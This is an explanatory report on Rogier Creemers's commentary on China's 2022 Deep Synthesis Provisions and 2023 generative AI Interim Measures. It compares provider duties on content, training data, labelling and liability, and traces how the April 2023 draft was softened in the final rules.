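# Rogier Creemers on China's deep synthesis and generative AI rules

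## What are the two sets of rules, and what has Creemers said about them?

The Deep Synthesis Provisions of 2022 and the Interim Measures for generative AI of 2023 are Chinese regulations on services that use algorithms to produce text, images, sound and video. Regulators wrote the Deep Synthesis Provisions mainly to address deepfakes, which are convincing fake pictures and recordings of real people. The Interim Measures came after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Both require companies that offer these services to keep prohibited material out of what the services produce.

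Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law and digital policy at Leiden University in the Netherlands, helped translate the draft generative AI rules in April 2023 and wrote a two-paragraph comment on them. He found the draft unsurprising. He seems to have published little else on either regulation, so much of any account of his views has to draw on his wider work on Chinese internet policy, and some of it is inference.

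### The CAC and the rank of its rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the agency that governs online content, issued both regulations jointly with other ministries. As a state agency, the CAC issues regulations and punishes companies. Under a second name, it is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace policy. In his contribution to DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of short expert comments on the April draft, Creemers dates the CAC's primary authority over online content to 2014.

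Article 3 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), a rather literal English title for the Deep Synthesis Provisions, makes the CAC responsible for coordinating supervision across the country. The telecommunications authorities and the police supervise within their own fields, and local offices divide the work the same way in each region.

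Both texts are departmental rules, a fairly low form of Chinese legislation. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass statutes, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations. Ministries and agencies write departmental rules, which rank below both and may not contradict either. The Deep Synthesis Provisions reflect this ranking. Article 1 bases them on three statutes (the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law) and a State Council regulation on internet information services. Under Article 2, any law or administrative regulation that provides otherwise prevails.

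Legal rank also affects punishment. The Deep Synthesis Provisions set no fines; Article 22 refers violations to the laws and administrative regulations above them. The April draft of the generative AI rules did much the same but added a fallback, as the English text in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) shows. Where higher law had no applicable provision, regulators could issue warnings and order corrections. If a company refused, or the case was serious, they were to suspend or end the service and impose a fine of between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, roughly 1,500 to 15,000 US dollars at the time. For a company the size of Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, losing the right to run a chatbot would be a far more serious penalty than such a trivial fine.

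Working at this level lets the CAC write rules without waiting for the legislature, so it can move quickly, as it did in 2023.

### Two definitions of nearly the same thing

"Deep synthesis" is a regulator's term that has never become common in English. Article 23 of the Provisions defines it as technology that uses generative and synthesis algorithms, such as deep learning and virtual reality, to make text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other online information. The article then gives an expressly open-ended list of six groups of examples: text generation, including question-and-answer dialogue; synthetic speech; music; altered faces and bodies; the generation or repair of other images; and digital characters and three-dimensional scenes.

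The April draft has a shorter definition. Article 2 defines generative AI as technologies that use algorithms, models or rules to generate text, images, audio, video, code or similar content. Matt Sheehan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in the DigiChina forum that the two texts cover almost exactly the same applications. He reads the draft as only adjusting the description of the technology and replacing the older text's "virtual scenes" with "code".

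That is right for most purposes, but the two definitions do not match exactly. The deep synthesis definition includes editing, so it covers software that restores an old photograph or changes the sound of a voice, while the draft mentioned only generation. The draft was also looser about technique. Read literally, its word "rules" would cover a simple program that fills names and numbers into a template, with no machine learning. Chatbots and image generators meet both definitions. Article 16 of the draft relied on this overlap, referring providers to the Deep Synthesis Provisions for the marking of generated images and video.

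Helen Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, remarked in the forum that the existing rules already gave regulators a solid foundation for governing chatbots, and found it interesting that the CAC had written new ones so soon. Sheehan attributes the new rules to a change in how the technology was being used. The Deep Synthesis Provisions covered text, but their drafters were thinking of audio and visual media and did not foresee chatbots with tens of millions of users. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* points to an underlying technical change. Earlier breakthroughs in machine learning produced systems for specific tasks, whereas the large language models behind ChatGPT are general in purpose.

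The dates support Sheehan. According to a law firm's summary, Rahmat Lim's *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023), the CAC released a draft of the Deep Synthesis Provisions for comment on 28 January 2022. It adopted the final text at an internal meeting on 3 November. The heads of the CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security issued it on 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The text appeared on the CAC's website on 11 December and took effect on 10 January 2023.

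Three months later, on 11 April 2023, the CAC published the draft rules on generative AI and invited comments until 10 May. Seven agencies, again led by the CAC, issued the final version, which the CAC published on 13 July and which took effect on 15 August. The generative AI rules took four months to go from public draft to legal force, compared with almost a year for the deep synthesis rules. During those four months, the drafters relaxed several of the duties they had first proposed. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* describes the final rules as directed at public-facing services and particularly concerned with the safety and security of information content. It finds a tension in the provisions between containing risk and encouraging innovation.

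### Creemers and his way of working

Creemers came to AI regulation through copyright and the media. In Kalavinka Advisors' interview *EU/China Relations, AI and the Realities of Technology Competition*, he recounts growing up in a small Belgian town, studying sinology, spending a year at Peking University and then taking a degree in international relations. His law doctorate at Maastricht University examined the gap between World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property and Chinese practice. He concluded that copyright in China is both a market mechanism and part of how the state regulates the media.

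In 2011 Creemers took a post at Oxford to research Chinese media regulation. The number of Chinese internet users was rising so fast that he could no longer study the media without also studying the internet. He also found that Chinese internet policy covered far more than content, including hardware manufacturing, the growth of online platforms and the government's ambitions in global digital governance. He returns to both interests, control of the media and state-led development, in his comment on the April draft.

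At Leiden he leads the project "The Smart State: Big Data, Artificial Intelligence and the Law in China", for which he received a grant from the Dutch research council NWO in 2017. According to his Leiden University staff profile, *Rogier Creemers*, the project is about the use of data in government to build a more effective administration. With Stanford University and the American think tank New America, he also helped set up DigiChina, which translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. Before that he did similar work on his own; Digital Asia Hub introduced him as editor of China Copyright and Media, a database of translated Chinese policy and regulatory documents.

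The translations are central to his work. He told Kalavinka Advisors that he relies mostly on policy and regulatory texts, which tend to be openly available even as some commercial databases have become harder for foreigners to use. He defended this approach in *Browsing Chinese policy documents with AI*, a June 2023 Leiden University article. He conceded that documents the Communist Party makes for foreign readers may well be propaganda, but said that a party of 95 million members also needs written instructions its own people can follow. The article was prompted by another NWO grant, for using AI to screen more of these documents than a team could read. He partly wanted to help Dutch officials, who in his experience often look at one law or policy paper and struggle to see how it fits the larger picture.

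Someone who has read twenty years of Chinese media rules is well placed to judge whether a new rule departs from earlier ones. It is harder to learn from published texts what companies and ministries argued about before a rule appeared, or how often anyone enforces it afterwards. Creemers is aware of at least part of this gap, since he hoped the AI project would eventually show how local governments carry out national technology policy.

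Creemers helped translate the April draft into English. DigiChina lists the translators, in random order, as Seaton Huang, Helen Toner, Zac Haluza and Creemers, with Graham Webster as editor. The credit doesn't say who translated which articles, so readers can't trace any particular wording to him. All four translators also wrote for the forum, and only the forum piece contains Creemers's opinion.

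### The record of his statements

Creemers had written about the CAC and its rules for years before regulators took up generative AI. His 2015 article "The Pivot in Chinese Cybergovernance" covers the period when the agency gained its powers. A footnote in *A Red Flag*, a law journal article on China's dilemma over generative AI, quotes the 2015 article's claim that the leadership changed institutions, regulation and policy "in order to regain control over the Internet". He later joined Toner and the analyst Paul Triolo in a DigiChina discussion of the draft rules on recommendation algorithms. Those rules created the algorithm filing system, a register of how companies' algorithms work, which the CAC reused for both deep synthesis and generative AI. In 2023 he published a portrait of the CAC, written with Jamie Horsley, and an article on Chinese cybersecurity law, which covers the statutes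 that rank above the agency's rules.

His one direct comment on the generative AI rules is the DigiChina piece of April 2023. In its opening paragraph, he places the draft in a series of similar CAC regulations going back to 2014. In the rest, he predicts that Chinese services will develop differently from Western ones, under political censorship but also an industrial policy that favours practical, task-specific uses.

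The piece covers only the draft. Creemers wrote it about three months before the Interim Measures appeared, so it cannot assess what the drafters changed. He does not mention the Deep Synthesis Provisions by name. It is reasonable to infer that he would count them in the series, since he wrote of very similar rules for "all kinds of online content production and distribution" and the CAC had issued the Provisions only months earlier. No separate analysis by him of the Provisions or the final Interim Measures has come to light, and the publications on his Leiden University profile, which run to 2023, include no title on either. He may have mentioned them in passing on Dutch and Belgian radio and podcasts, where he is a frequent guest.

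The interview with Kalavinka Advisors is longer and broader. It is undated, but Creemers expects the European Union's AI Act to come into force "by the summer" and treats Donald Trump's return to the presidency as a possibility, which suggests early 2024. He names neither regulation, but his account of the "tech rectification" is the most useful passage for understanding them. This campaign, which ran from about 2020 to 2022, put China's large internet companies under tighter control, and Creemers had also written a working paper on it. He explains what the government wanted from the campaign and how far it was softening its approach afterwards.

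Elsewhere in the interview, Creemers mentions watermarking as a partial solution to the problem of identifying AI-generated content. The question was about policymakers in general, and his answer is about protecting "the values of openness and freedom we cherish", so it isn't evidence of his opinion of China's labelling rules. He also suspected that generative AI was going through "a bit of a hype cycle" and that much of the alarm about it would prove unfounded.

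Since then, his remarks on Chinese AI have mostly been brief comments to the press. His Dutch-language profile, Leiden University's *Rogier Creemers*, lists a radio appearance about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, under a headline about its departure from the American model. In March 2025 he told Times Higher Education that a Chinese company is expected to support the government's development goals, as Leiden University's *Rogier Creemers in Times Higher Education* (2025) reports. That remark concerns industrial policy more than content rules.

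Creemers' most recent comment, from February 2026, is the closest to the subject of the two regulations. Leiden University's *Rogier Creemers on CNN about Sundance 2.0* (2026) quotes one sentence: "The more capable these apps become, the more potentially harmful they become." "Sundance" is almost certainly a slip for Seedance 2.0, a video generator from TikTok's parent company ByteDance. Axios' *Hollywood's copyright fight meets China's AI boom* (2026) reported that month on the legal fight Seedance had set off with the film industry, and said that Chinese models ship with fewer safeguards for copyrighted material and people's likenesses. A video generator fits the definitions of both deep synthesis and generative AI, but in the quoted sentence Creemers discusses what such tools can do, not whether China's rules are adequate to them.

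## What must providers do about content, and why does Creemers find this unsurprising?

Creemers saw the April draft as a continuation of the content rules that the CAC had issued since 2014. In the DigiChina forum, he said that its lists of prohibited content, liability for major service providers, and security requirements "echo earlier forms of regulation." He cited no earlier rule by name, so the claim needs checking against the earlier rules, several of which he had translated himself.

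The CAC's authority over online content rests on one sentence in DigiChina's *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014), which Creemers translated for his blog. In it, the State Council makes the agency responsible for managing internet content nationwide and for enforcing the rules. The notice doesn't define content or mention any technology. Kuo (2023), in *In a League of Its Own*, interviewed Creemers for The Diplomat three months after the Interim Measures took effect. He said the CAC has authority over online content, "which it has taken to include AI content recommendation and generation".

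He also told Kuo that the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 had consolidated the 2014 decision by treating undesirable content as a cybersecurity risk. A Chinese "security assessment" may therefore examine how well a company keeps banned opinions off its service, as well as how well it keeps hackers out. In *China's Cybersecurity Regime*, Creemers (2022) traces such security measures to the late 1990s and finds that they were fragmented until the leadership began to centralise them in 2014.

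Zhang's review *The Emergence of China's Smart State* covers a book in which Creemers and Horsley describe the CAC. According to Zhang, they attribute the agency's rapid rise to backing from the central party-state, the growth of online content and the need to protect users' data. Zhang doubts that the CAC has overtaken the Central Propaganda Department in practice. Still, an agency that grew this way could be expected to treat a chatbot as another source of content.

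### The three features in the texts

The security requirements match existing rules most closely. Article 6 of the April draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), required a security assessment and an algorithm filing before a service opened to the public, and named the existing rules to follow for each. The filing procedure came from the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms.

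The assessment came from a 2018 regulation that Creemers translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018). The regulation covers forums, microblogs, chat rooms, short videos and any other service that lets people express opinions or incite others to act. Under Article 5, a company examines its own staffing, identity checks, logs, defences against unlawful information and arrangements for helping the police. According to an unsigned foreword to the translation, the regulation put no new limits on content and only required more self-inspection.

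Both duties remain in the final generative AI rules. Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023; text from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws) applies them to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", the category created in 2018. Articles 19 and 20 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions do the same.

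The lists of prohibited content are nearly as similar. Article 4 of the April draft bans subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. Article 4 of the Interim Measures has largely the same list and adds harm to the nation's image. Most of these items already appear in Article 6 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), the general rules on online content.

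The Deep Synthesis Provisions are less specific. Their draft, which Creemers translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions* (2022), listed subversion, pornography and false information. Article 6 of the final text, in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), mostly refers to whatever higher law prohibits and adds a ban on fake news.

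The clause on "core socialist values" has changed more than the lists. These are twelve official values, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Under Article 6 of the Cybersecurity Law, in Registration China's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, the state promotes their dissemination. The Deep Synthesis Provisions give them as one purpose of the regulation. In the April draft, generated content itself "shall reflect" them, which turns a statement of state policy into a standard for software output. In the forum, Seaton Huang, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the term nebulous but agreed with Creemers that the draft did not depart from existing content policy.

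Liability fits his argument less well. Chinese regulators have long made companies police what users do on their services. China Law & Practice's *Provisions for the Administration of Online Audio and Video Information Services* (2020) summarises an early rule on deepfakes, Article 13 of the 2019 provisions, which required a service to refute rumours its users spread with deep-learning fakes and to notify the authorities. Article 11 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions extends this duty to synthetic content in general. Article 7 gives providers "primary responsibility for information security", and Article 10 requires them to review both users' inputs and the resulting outputs.

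All these rules distinguish the company from the author. The 2019 rules on online content, for instance, have separate chapters for producers, platforms and users. Article 5 of the April draft and Article 9 of the Interim Measures make the provider responsible as the *producer* of what its model generates, which no earlier Chinese rule had done to an AI company. A producer is generally liable directly, while a company that only supplies a technical service is liable if it knew, or should have known, of the violation. Creemers wrote of the "location" of liability, which is still the large service company, though that company is now liable on new grounds.

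Several smaller duties also have precedents. China Services Info's *China issues regulation for online audio video services* reports that the 2019 audio-visual rules required identity checks, content review, and conspicuous marks on audio and video altered with deep learning.

| Duty | Earlier rule | Deep Synthesis Provisions | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify users' identities | 2019 audio-visual rules | Article 9 | No separate article |
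| Label synthetic content | 2019 audio-visual rules | Articles 16 to 18 | Article 12 |
| Set out users' obligations in an agreement | 2019 audio-visual rules, Article 14 | Article 8 | Article 9 |
| Handle complaints | 2018 security assessment rules, Article 5 | Article 12 | Article 15 |
| File algorithms | 2021 algorithm rules | Article 19 | Article 17 |

The Interim Measures have no identity article, but this makes little difference to a public chatbot, because it is also a deep synthesis service and falls under Article 9 of the earlier deep synthesis rules.

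The CAC made a similar point in an explanatory note attached to the Chinese text of the 2022 deep synthesis draft. It said that the 2019 content rules, the 2019 audio-visual rules and the 2021 algorithm rules had already set requirements for this technology, and that the new provisions would refine them.

### A chatbot from training to complaint

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has obligations under the final rules that begin with the training data. Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires the data, and any existing model the company builds on, to come from lawful sources. The company may not infringe intellectual property, and it needs consent or another legal basis to use personal information. It must also take effective measures to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. If it employs people to label examples, Article 8 requires it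 to give them clear instructions and training and to spot-check their work.

Under Article 7 of the 2018 regulation, the company must assess its security before launch and send the report to the local cyberspace office and the police. It must also file its algorithm with the CAC, with details such as the form of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. Article 13 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires app stores to check for the assessment and the filing.

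Users then register, typically with a mobile phone number, and accept a service agreement. The company must use software or staff to screen their questions and the chatbot's answers, and keep a database of features that help it recognise illegal material.

If a chatbot wrongly tells a user that a local bank has collapsed, the user can complain to the company that provides it, which must publish its complaints procedure and response times, or go straight to the regulators under Article 18 of the Interim Measures. The rules prohibit false and harmful information, so the company would probably have to treat the answer as illegal content. Article 14 would then require it to stop generating the claim, remove it, correct the model by further training or similar means, and report the matter. If people have been spreading the story, the company must also refute it. If the user had deliberately got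 the chatbot to invent a bank run to cause panic, the company would also have to act against the user, for example by suspending the account, and keep records. Under Article 19, regulators inspecting the service can require the company to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithm.

Someone who handled compliance for a Chinese microblog in 2020 would find most of these duties familiar, such as the identity check and the complaints channel, but the duties on training data and the duty to retrain a model in response to its output would be new.

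### The case that the draft was new

Helen Toner's contribution to the forum begins with training data. The Deep Synthesis Provisions cover it briefly in Article 14, which requires data security and compliance with personal information law. Article 7 of the April draft went much further, requiring providers to exclude material that infringed intellectual property and to "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Toner thought this might push Chinese developers to build better data filters, but that they would more likely struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep pace with foreign competitors.

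None of Creemers's three features covers Article 7's rules on training data. Some of these rules could be seen as content control at an earlier stage, since a model that isn't trained on banned material is less likely to reproduce it. But the rules on copyright and consent for personal data have little to do with political censorship.

Toner's other point concerns APIs, the programming interfaces that let one company build a product on another's model. Article 5 of the draft made the company offering the interface responsible for all the content produced. Toner observed that this would include problems caused by a client's choices about how to design an app or restrict its users. The draft appeared to settle in one sentence how to divide such responsibility, a question European Union policymakers had been puzzling over for months.

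The Deep Synthesis Provisions have a separate category of "technical supporters", with fewer duties than the companies that offer services to users. The draft of the Interim Measures departed from that model, and the final version kept the change. Article 22 still defines companies that provide generative services through interfaces as providers.

Matt Sheehan called the partial duplication of the deep synthesis rules a "whack-a-mole problem" because regulators who write a separate rule for each application must write another whenever the applications change. He also thought the CAC could draft the new rules so quickly because it could reuse tools such as algorithm filing. Creemers would expect that reuse, but his argument doesn't explain why the CAC needed new rules within months if they so resembled the old ones. Sheehan explains the timing by the sudden popularity of chatbots. He pointed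 to the new requirement that output be "true and accurate", which makes sense for a language model but not for an image generator.

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, later reached a conclusion close to Creemers's by tracing the origins of the regulations' terms and provisions. He found that worries about online content were the "through line" in China's early rules on algorithms and AI. But the CAC's content mandate does not explain two other features of the rules. The 2021 algorithm rules protect workers whose schedules are set by software, a provision that followed public anger over a 2020 magazine article about food delivery drivers. Technology companies also persuaded regulators to write "deep synthesis" instead of the more alarming "deepfakes".

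Paul Triolo, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, made the strongest claim that chatbots posed a new problem for China's censors, who had spent decades blocking websites and watching for forbidden words. He argued that keyword filtering would not work on a chatbot, because each user can phrase a question in a new way and receive an answer that nobody has written before. Companies would instead have to build political limits into the model through their choice of training data and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more like the ones rated highly. If the limits were too strict, the answers would become predictable and dull. Triolo doubted that the CAC's traditional content regulators were equipped to supervise this work.

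Triolo went too far in suggesting that censors would be unable to monitor or block a chatbot's output. Article 10 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which was already in force, required providers to review both prompts and results, and a company can run a second filter over a finished answer before showing it. But filters miss paraphrases and allusions, and Triolo was right that neither a filter nor a list of blocked words can make a model give an acceptable answer to a sensitive question.

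Most of this is compatible with Creemers's argument, which concerns what regulators demand, while Triolo's concerns how engineers might comply. Creemers assumed that Chinese services would face political censorship, and he called the rules unsurprising only "in a way". Toner's objections are harder to reconcile with his argument. The drafters regulated the training data and treated the provider as the author of every answer, which extended control to stages of production that the rules for forums and video sites had not covered. The aims and many of the tools were old, as Creemers said, but a company that already complied with the older rules still had a great deal of new work to do.

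### Labels since 2025

The labelling duty has continued to grow. The 2019 audio-visual rules covered altered sound and video, and the Deep Synthesis Provisions added text and virtual scenes. Article 16 of the Provisions requires an unobtrusive mark on all generated or edited content. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label where the public might be misled, including on text from services that imitate human conversation. Article 18 forbids anyone to remove either. The Interim Measures kept the April draft's reference to these provisions.

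New labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 also cover companies that only distribute AI-generated content. They kept the arrangement in the draft that the CAC released a year earlier, which Conventus Law describes. AI services must add visible labels and write the provider's name or code and a content number into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with it. Social media platforms must check the metadata of uploads and, if they find an AI mark, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no mark, the platform labels the content as likely AI-generated when the uploader says that AI made it, and as "suspected" when the platform itself detects signs of AI. Users are supposed to declare synthetic content when they post it, and app stores must check that apps offer the required labelling functions.

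The draft also let users request a copy without a visible label if the service agreement made them responsible for labelling and the provider kept logs for at least six months. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, gives the technical details. A compliance guide by Tech Jack Solutions mentions, for example, spoken notices for audio and a size rule for visible labels based on 5% of an image's shortest side.

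Creemers does not appear to have commented on the 2025 rules. The checks they impose on platforms fit his account well, since regulators have again made large online services responsible for policing what users post.

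## What was softened between the draft and the final rules, and how does that fit his view?

The Interim Measures of July 2023 are milder than the April draft on most points, but not on prohibited content or who is responsible for it. The drafters dropped a deadline, a set of fines and a guarantee of accuracy that no developer could have given. They also exempted research and in-house use. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, an analysis by MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, ranks the measures among the most heavily amended regulations in the CAC's history. A remark Creemers later made about Chinese technology regulation in general offers a way to judge the changes.

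| Matter | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Article 2: research, development and use of products; services to the public | Article 2: services to the public; research and internal use exempt |
| Accuracy of output | Article 4: "true and accurate" | Article 4: effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Article 7: ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Article 7: effective measures to increase them |
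| Prohibited output | Article 15: filter it, and prevent repetition within three months | Article 14: stop and remove it promptly, correct the model, report it |
| Real names | Article 9: required | No article |
| Security assessment | Article 6: every public service, before launch | Article 17: services able to influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Promotion of AI | Article 3 | Articles 3, 5 and 6 |
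| Fines where no higher law applies | Article 20: 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Issuing bodies | CAC | CAC and six others |

### What a provider has to guarantee

Kimball Chen, then a student editor at DigiChina, objected in its forum to the draft's words "true and accurate." Chen argued that a language model learns patterns from text that is partly wrong, without understanding which parts are true. The draft also left open whether an incomplete answer would count as untrue.

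The final version requires only "effective measures" suited to the type of service. *Full steam ahead* (2023), a note from the London law firm Slaughter and May, describes this as a shift from outcomes to process. A provider would have been in breach under the draft if its chatbot gave the wrong year for a treaty. Under the Interim Measures, a regulator would have to consider what the provider had done to prevent such errors, and having tested the model properly might be a good defence.

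Article 7, on training data, changed in the same way. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) calls the draft's standard "effectively impossible". In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, legal researchers Sun and Zeng explain that the standard was impractical because developers depend heavily on material from the open internet, and nobody can vouch for all of it. The duties on copyright and personal information stayed, and the drafters added a requirement that any existing model a company builds on must also come from a lawful source.

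The draft's three-month deadline had worried developers because retraining is expensive. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* explains that companies would have had to adjust their models outside the normal development cycle, including old versions they still supported. The burden would probably have fallen hardest on open-source developers, who release their models for others to use, according to the article. Article 14 of the final rules still mentions retraining as a way to correct a model but sets no deadline, so providers have more time to do it. Unlike the draft, it also requires them to report illegal content to the authorities, which makes it harder to handle the problem privately.

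### Who falls outside the rules

How much the exemption in Article 2 softened the rules depends on how one reads the draft. In DigiChina's English translation, the draft applied to "the research, development, and use" of generative products and, separately, to services for the public. Helen Toner thought it would be unusual to hold researchers to such standards, and noticed that the later articles all addressed only providers of products and services. The Chinese sentence is more compact, and can be read as covering only those who develop or use such products *in order to* serve the public in mainland China. On that reading, the draft never covered pure research, and the new clause mainly makes this explicit.

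段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, wrote in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development") that the exemption greatly reduces the compliance burden during model development and eases the worries of companies that want to use generative AI internally to work more efficiently. In April, Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan of the law firm Covington & Burling had asked whether "the public" included business customers. The final text only partly settles this, according to Sun and Zeng, although the CAC's WeChat account published an expert opinion in favour of letting exempt organisations supply the technology to one another.

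A hospital that trains a model to summarise patient files for its own doctors falls outside the Interim Measures, so it needs no security assessment under them and has no duty to improve the diversity of its training data. It must still comply with the statutes on cybersecurity and personal information. A company that sells such a tool to hospitals is in a less certain position, because Sun and Zeng read the deep synthesis and algorithm rules as making no exception for services that only businesses use.

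### Where commentators disagree

The draft required a security assessment from every service open to the public, but the final rules require one only from services that can influence opinion or mobilise people. In *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* (2023), Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, counts the new clause among the concessions. Slaughter and May call it "a tightening", but the wording supports Zhang's reading.

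The concession may not help a chatbot company much. A general chatbot almost certainly counts as such a service, though a program that turns a shop's product data into catalogue entries might not. Jia and Wang (2023) also note in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* that the final text no longer requires companies to complete the assessment before they open to the public, but the 2018 assessment rules already require new services to do so.

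Zhang's later paper, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), makes the assessment seem more burdensome. It describes the assessment as a licensing requirement that no other country had imposed on such services, and cites lawyers who found it stricter and slower than the usual assessments of online services. But the first approvals came quickly. Two weeks after the rules took effect, eight companies, including Baidu and the AI company SenseTime, had permission to launch their chatbots.

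Jia and Wang concluded that deleting the real-name registration requirement technically allowed people to use these services anonymously. Cooley's *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a law firm's summary, also lists the deletion as a notable change. However, the Deep Synthesis Provisions still require public chatbots to check users' identities.

It is harder to judge whether the inspection rules were softened. Sun and Zeng find the final duty narrower but stricter. They read Article 19 as requiring companies to hand over their actual training data and algorithms, whereas the draft asked for descriptions. The article requires companies to explain both and to provide "necessary technical, data, and other supports". An inspector could stretch that phrase to cover the data itself, but it doesn't explicitly require that. The drafters also gave companies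 some protection by requiring inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential.

Some of the softening weakened protections for users. The final rules dropped the draft's ban on providers building profiles of users from what they typed, and the duty to prevent addiction and excessive reliance now covers only minors. The rules also became stricter for foreign companies, since a new Article 20 lets the CAC have other bodies block services from abroad that break Chinese rules.

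### What the drafters kept

Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a marked-up comparison of the two Chinese texts, shows that the ban on prohibited content survived with some edits. The drafters deleted the open-ended item on content that might upset the economic or social order and changed "false information" to "false and harmful information". Generated content no longer has to "reflect" the core socialist values, but anyone who provides or uses a service must "uphold" them. The drafters also added harm to national security and interests to the list of prohibited content.

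The final rules also keep the provider responsible as a producer but change the term. The draft had called it the producer of *generated* content, which Sun and Zeng describe as a new and undefined term. The final rules use "producers of online information content", a category from the CAC's 2019 content rules. This brings the text closer to the older regulations, which fits Creemers's description of the draft. The change doesn't settle how far a company is responsible for output that a user's question prompted. The new service agreements with users may spread some of the risk, but Sun and Zeng do not think a company can use them to pass on all of its liability.

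### Development clauses and more ministries

The final rules have three articles in favour of innovation, up from one in the draft, and cite the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as an additional legal basis. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight and provides for "tolerant and cautious" supervision, graded by type of service. Articles 5 and 6 encourage new applications, shared computing power, public training data and Chinese participation in international rule-making, but none of the three articles sets a budget or a date.

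Joint issue is routine, so the growth from one issuing agency to seven does not necessarily mean a defeat for the CAC. As Sheehan records, the CAC also published the drafts of its algorithm and deep synthesis rules alone, then issued the final versions with three and two other bodies respectively. The identity of the new signatories matters more than their number. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, signed second, and the Carnegie Endowment treats the order of signatures as a measure of bureaucratic influence. The China Project expected the science ministry, which signed fourth, to counterbalance the CAC's concern with security and information control.

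Agencies that co-sign rules sometimes add clauses to them. Sheehan thinks the market regulator, a co-signatory of the 2021 algorithm rules, requested their ban on monopolistic practices. The NDRC or the science ministry may have supplied the 2023 development clauses in the same way, though no published record confirms it.

### Why the drafters gave way

The clauses on accuracy, training data and retraining drew criticism from the start. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the draft met "unprecedented pushback" from China's AI policy community. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments. Baidu, which had released its Ernie chatbot to invited users a month before the draft appeared, lobbied quietly for similar changes.

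Sun and Zeng also name Xiaomi, SenseTime and several other companies, as well as research institutes attached to government bodies such as the industry ministry. In an earlier article, *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (2023), they used public statements by companies and lawyers to infer what those groups had probably said in their formal comments. They say only that the later changes "appear attributable" to such feedback, which is sensibly cautious because so much of the lobbying happened in private.

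The CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, which is a little odd because the comment period had ended less than two weeks earlier. The drafters may have taken account of the main objections before the deadline. They may also have kept bargaining with the other ministries until the rules were jointly issued in July.

Industry complaints explain which clauses changed better than they explain why the CAC listened. MERICS points to economic strategy and American export controls. Since October 2022, the controls had restricted Chinese companies' access to the advanced chips needed to train large models, and the CAC was regulating an industry in an international race. The Carnegie Endowment adds the state of the economy. Growth had fallen to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. Officials revising the draft in the spring of 2023 could not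 have known that the chip controls would prove less damaging than many had feared. The damage was limited because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and the American chipmaker Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the controls.

Angela Zhang puts more weight on the state's own interests. The Chinese government makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to regulate them strictly. Zhang also argues that harms such as job losses and discrimination had not yet seriously threatened political stability. Her account explains the final text well but the April draft poorly, since a government set on helping its AI companies would hardly have begun with a standard they could not meet. MERICS's account, in which economic and geopolitical pressure forced a content regulator to retreat, fits the sequence better and allows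 for agencies having different aims. Zhang does not expect the leniency to last indefinitely. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* reports Zhang's view that Chinese regulation goes from relaxed to suddenly strict, then relaxes again.

### Tone and substance

In the Kalavinka Advisors interview, Creemers saw little sign that the Chinese government regretted the tech rectification campaign, and said the new regulatory status quo was "here to stay". But he thought officials recognised that they had carried out the campaign too disruptively. As examples of the change, he said that gaming companies had protested against draft rules that would have severely limited their earnings, and the senior official responsible had lost their job. The government had also somewhat softened its "very onerous" rules on exporting data. He therefore expected "a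 difference of tone, if less one of substance".

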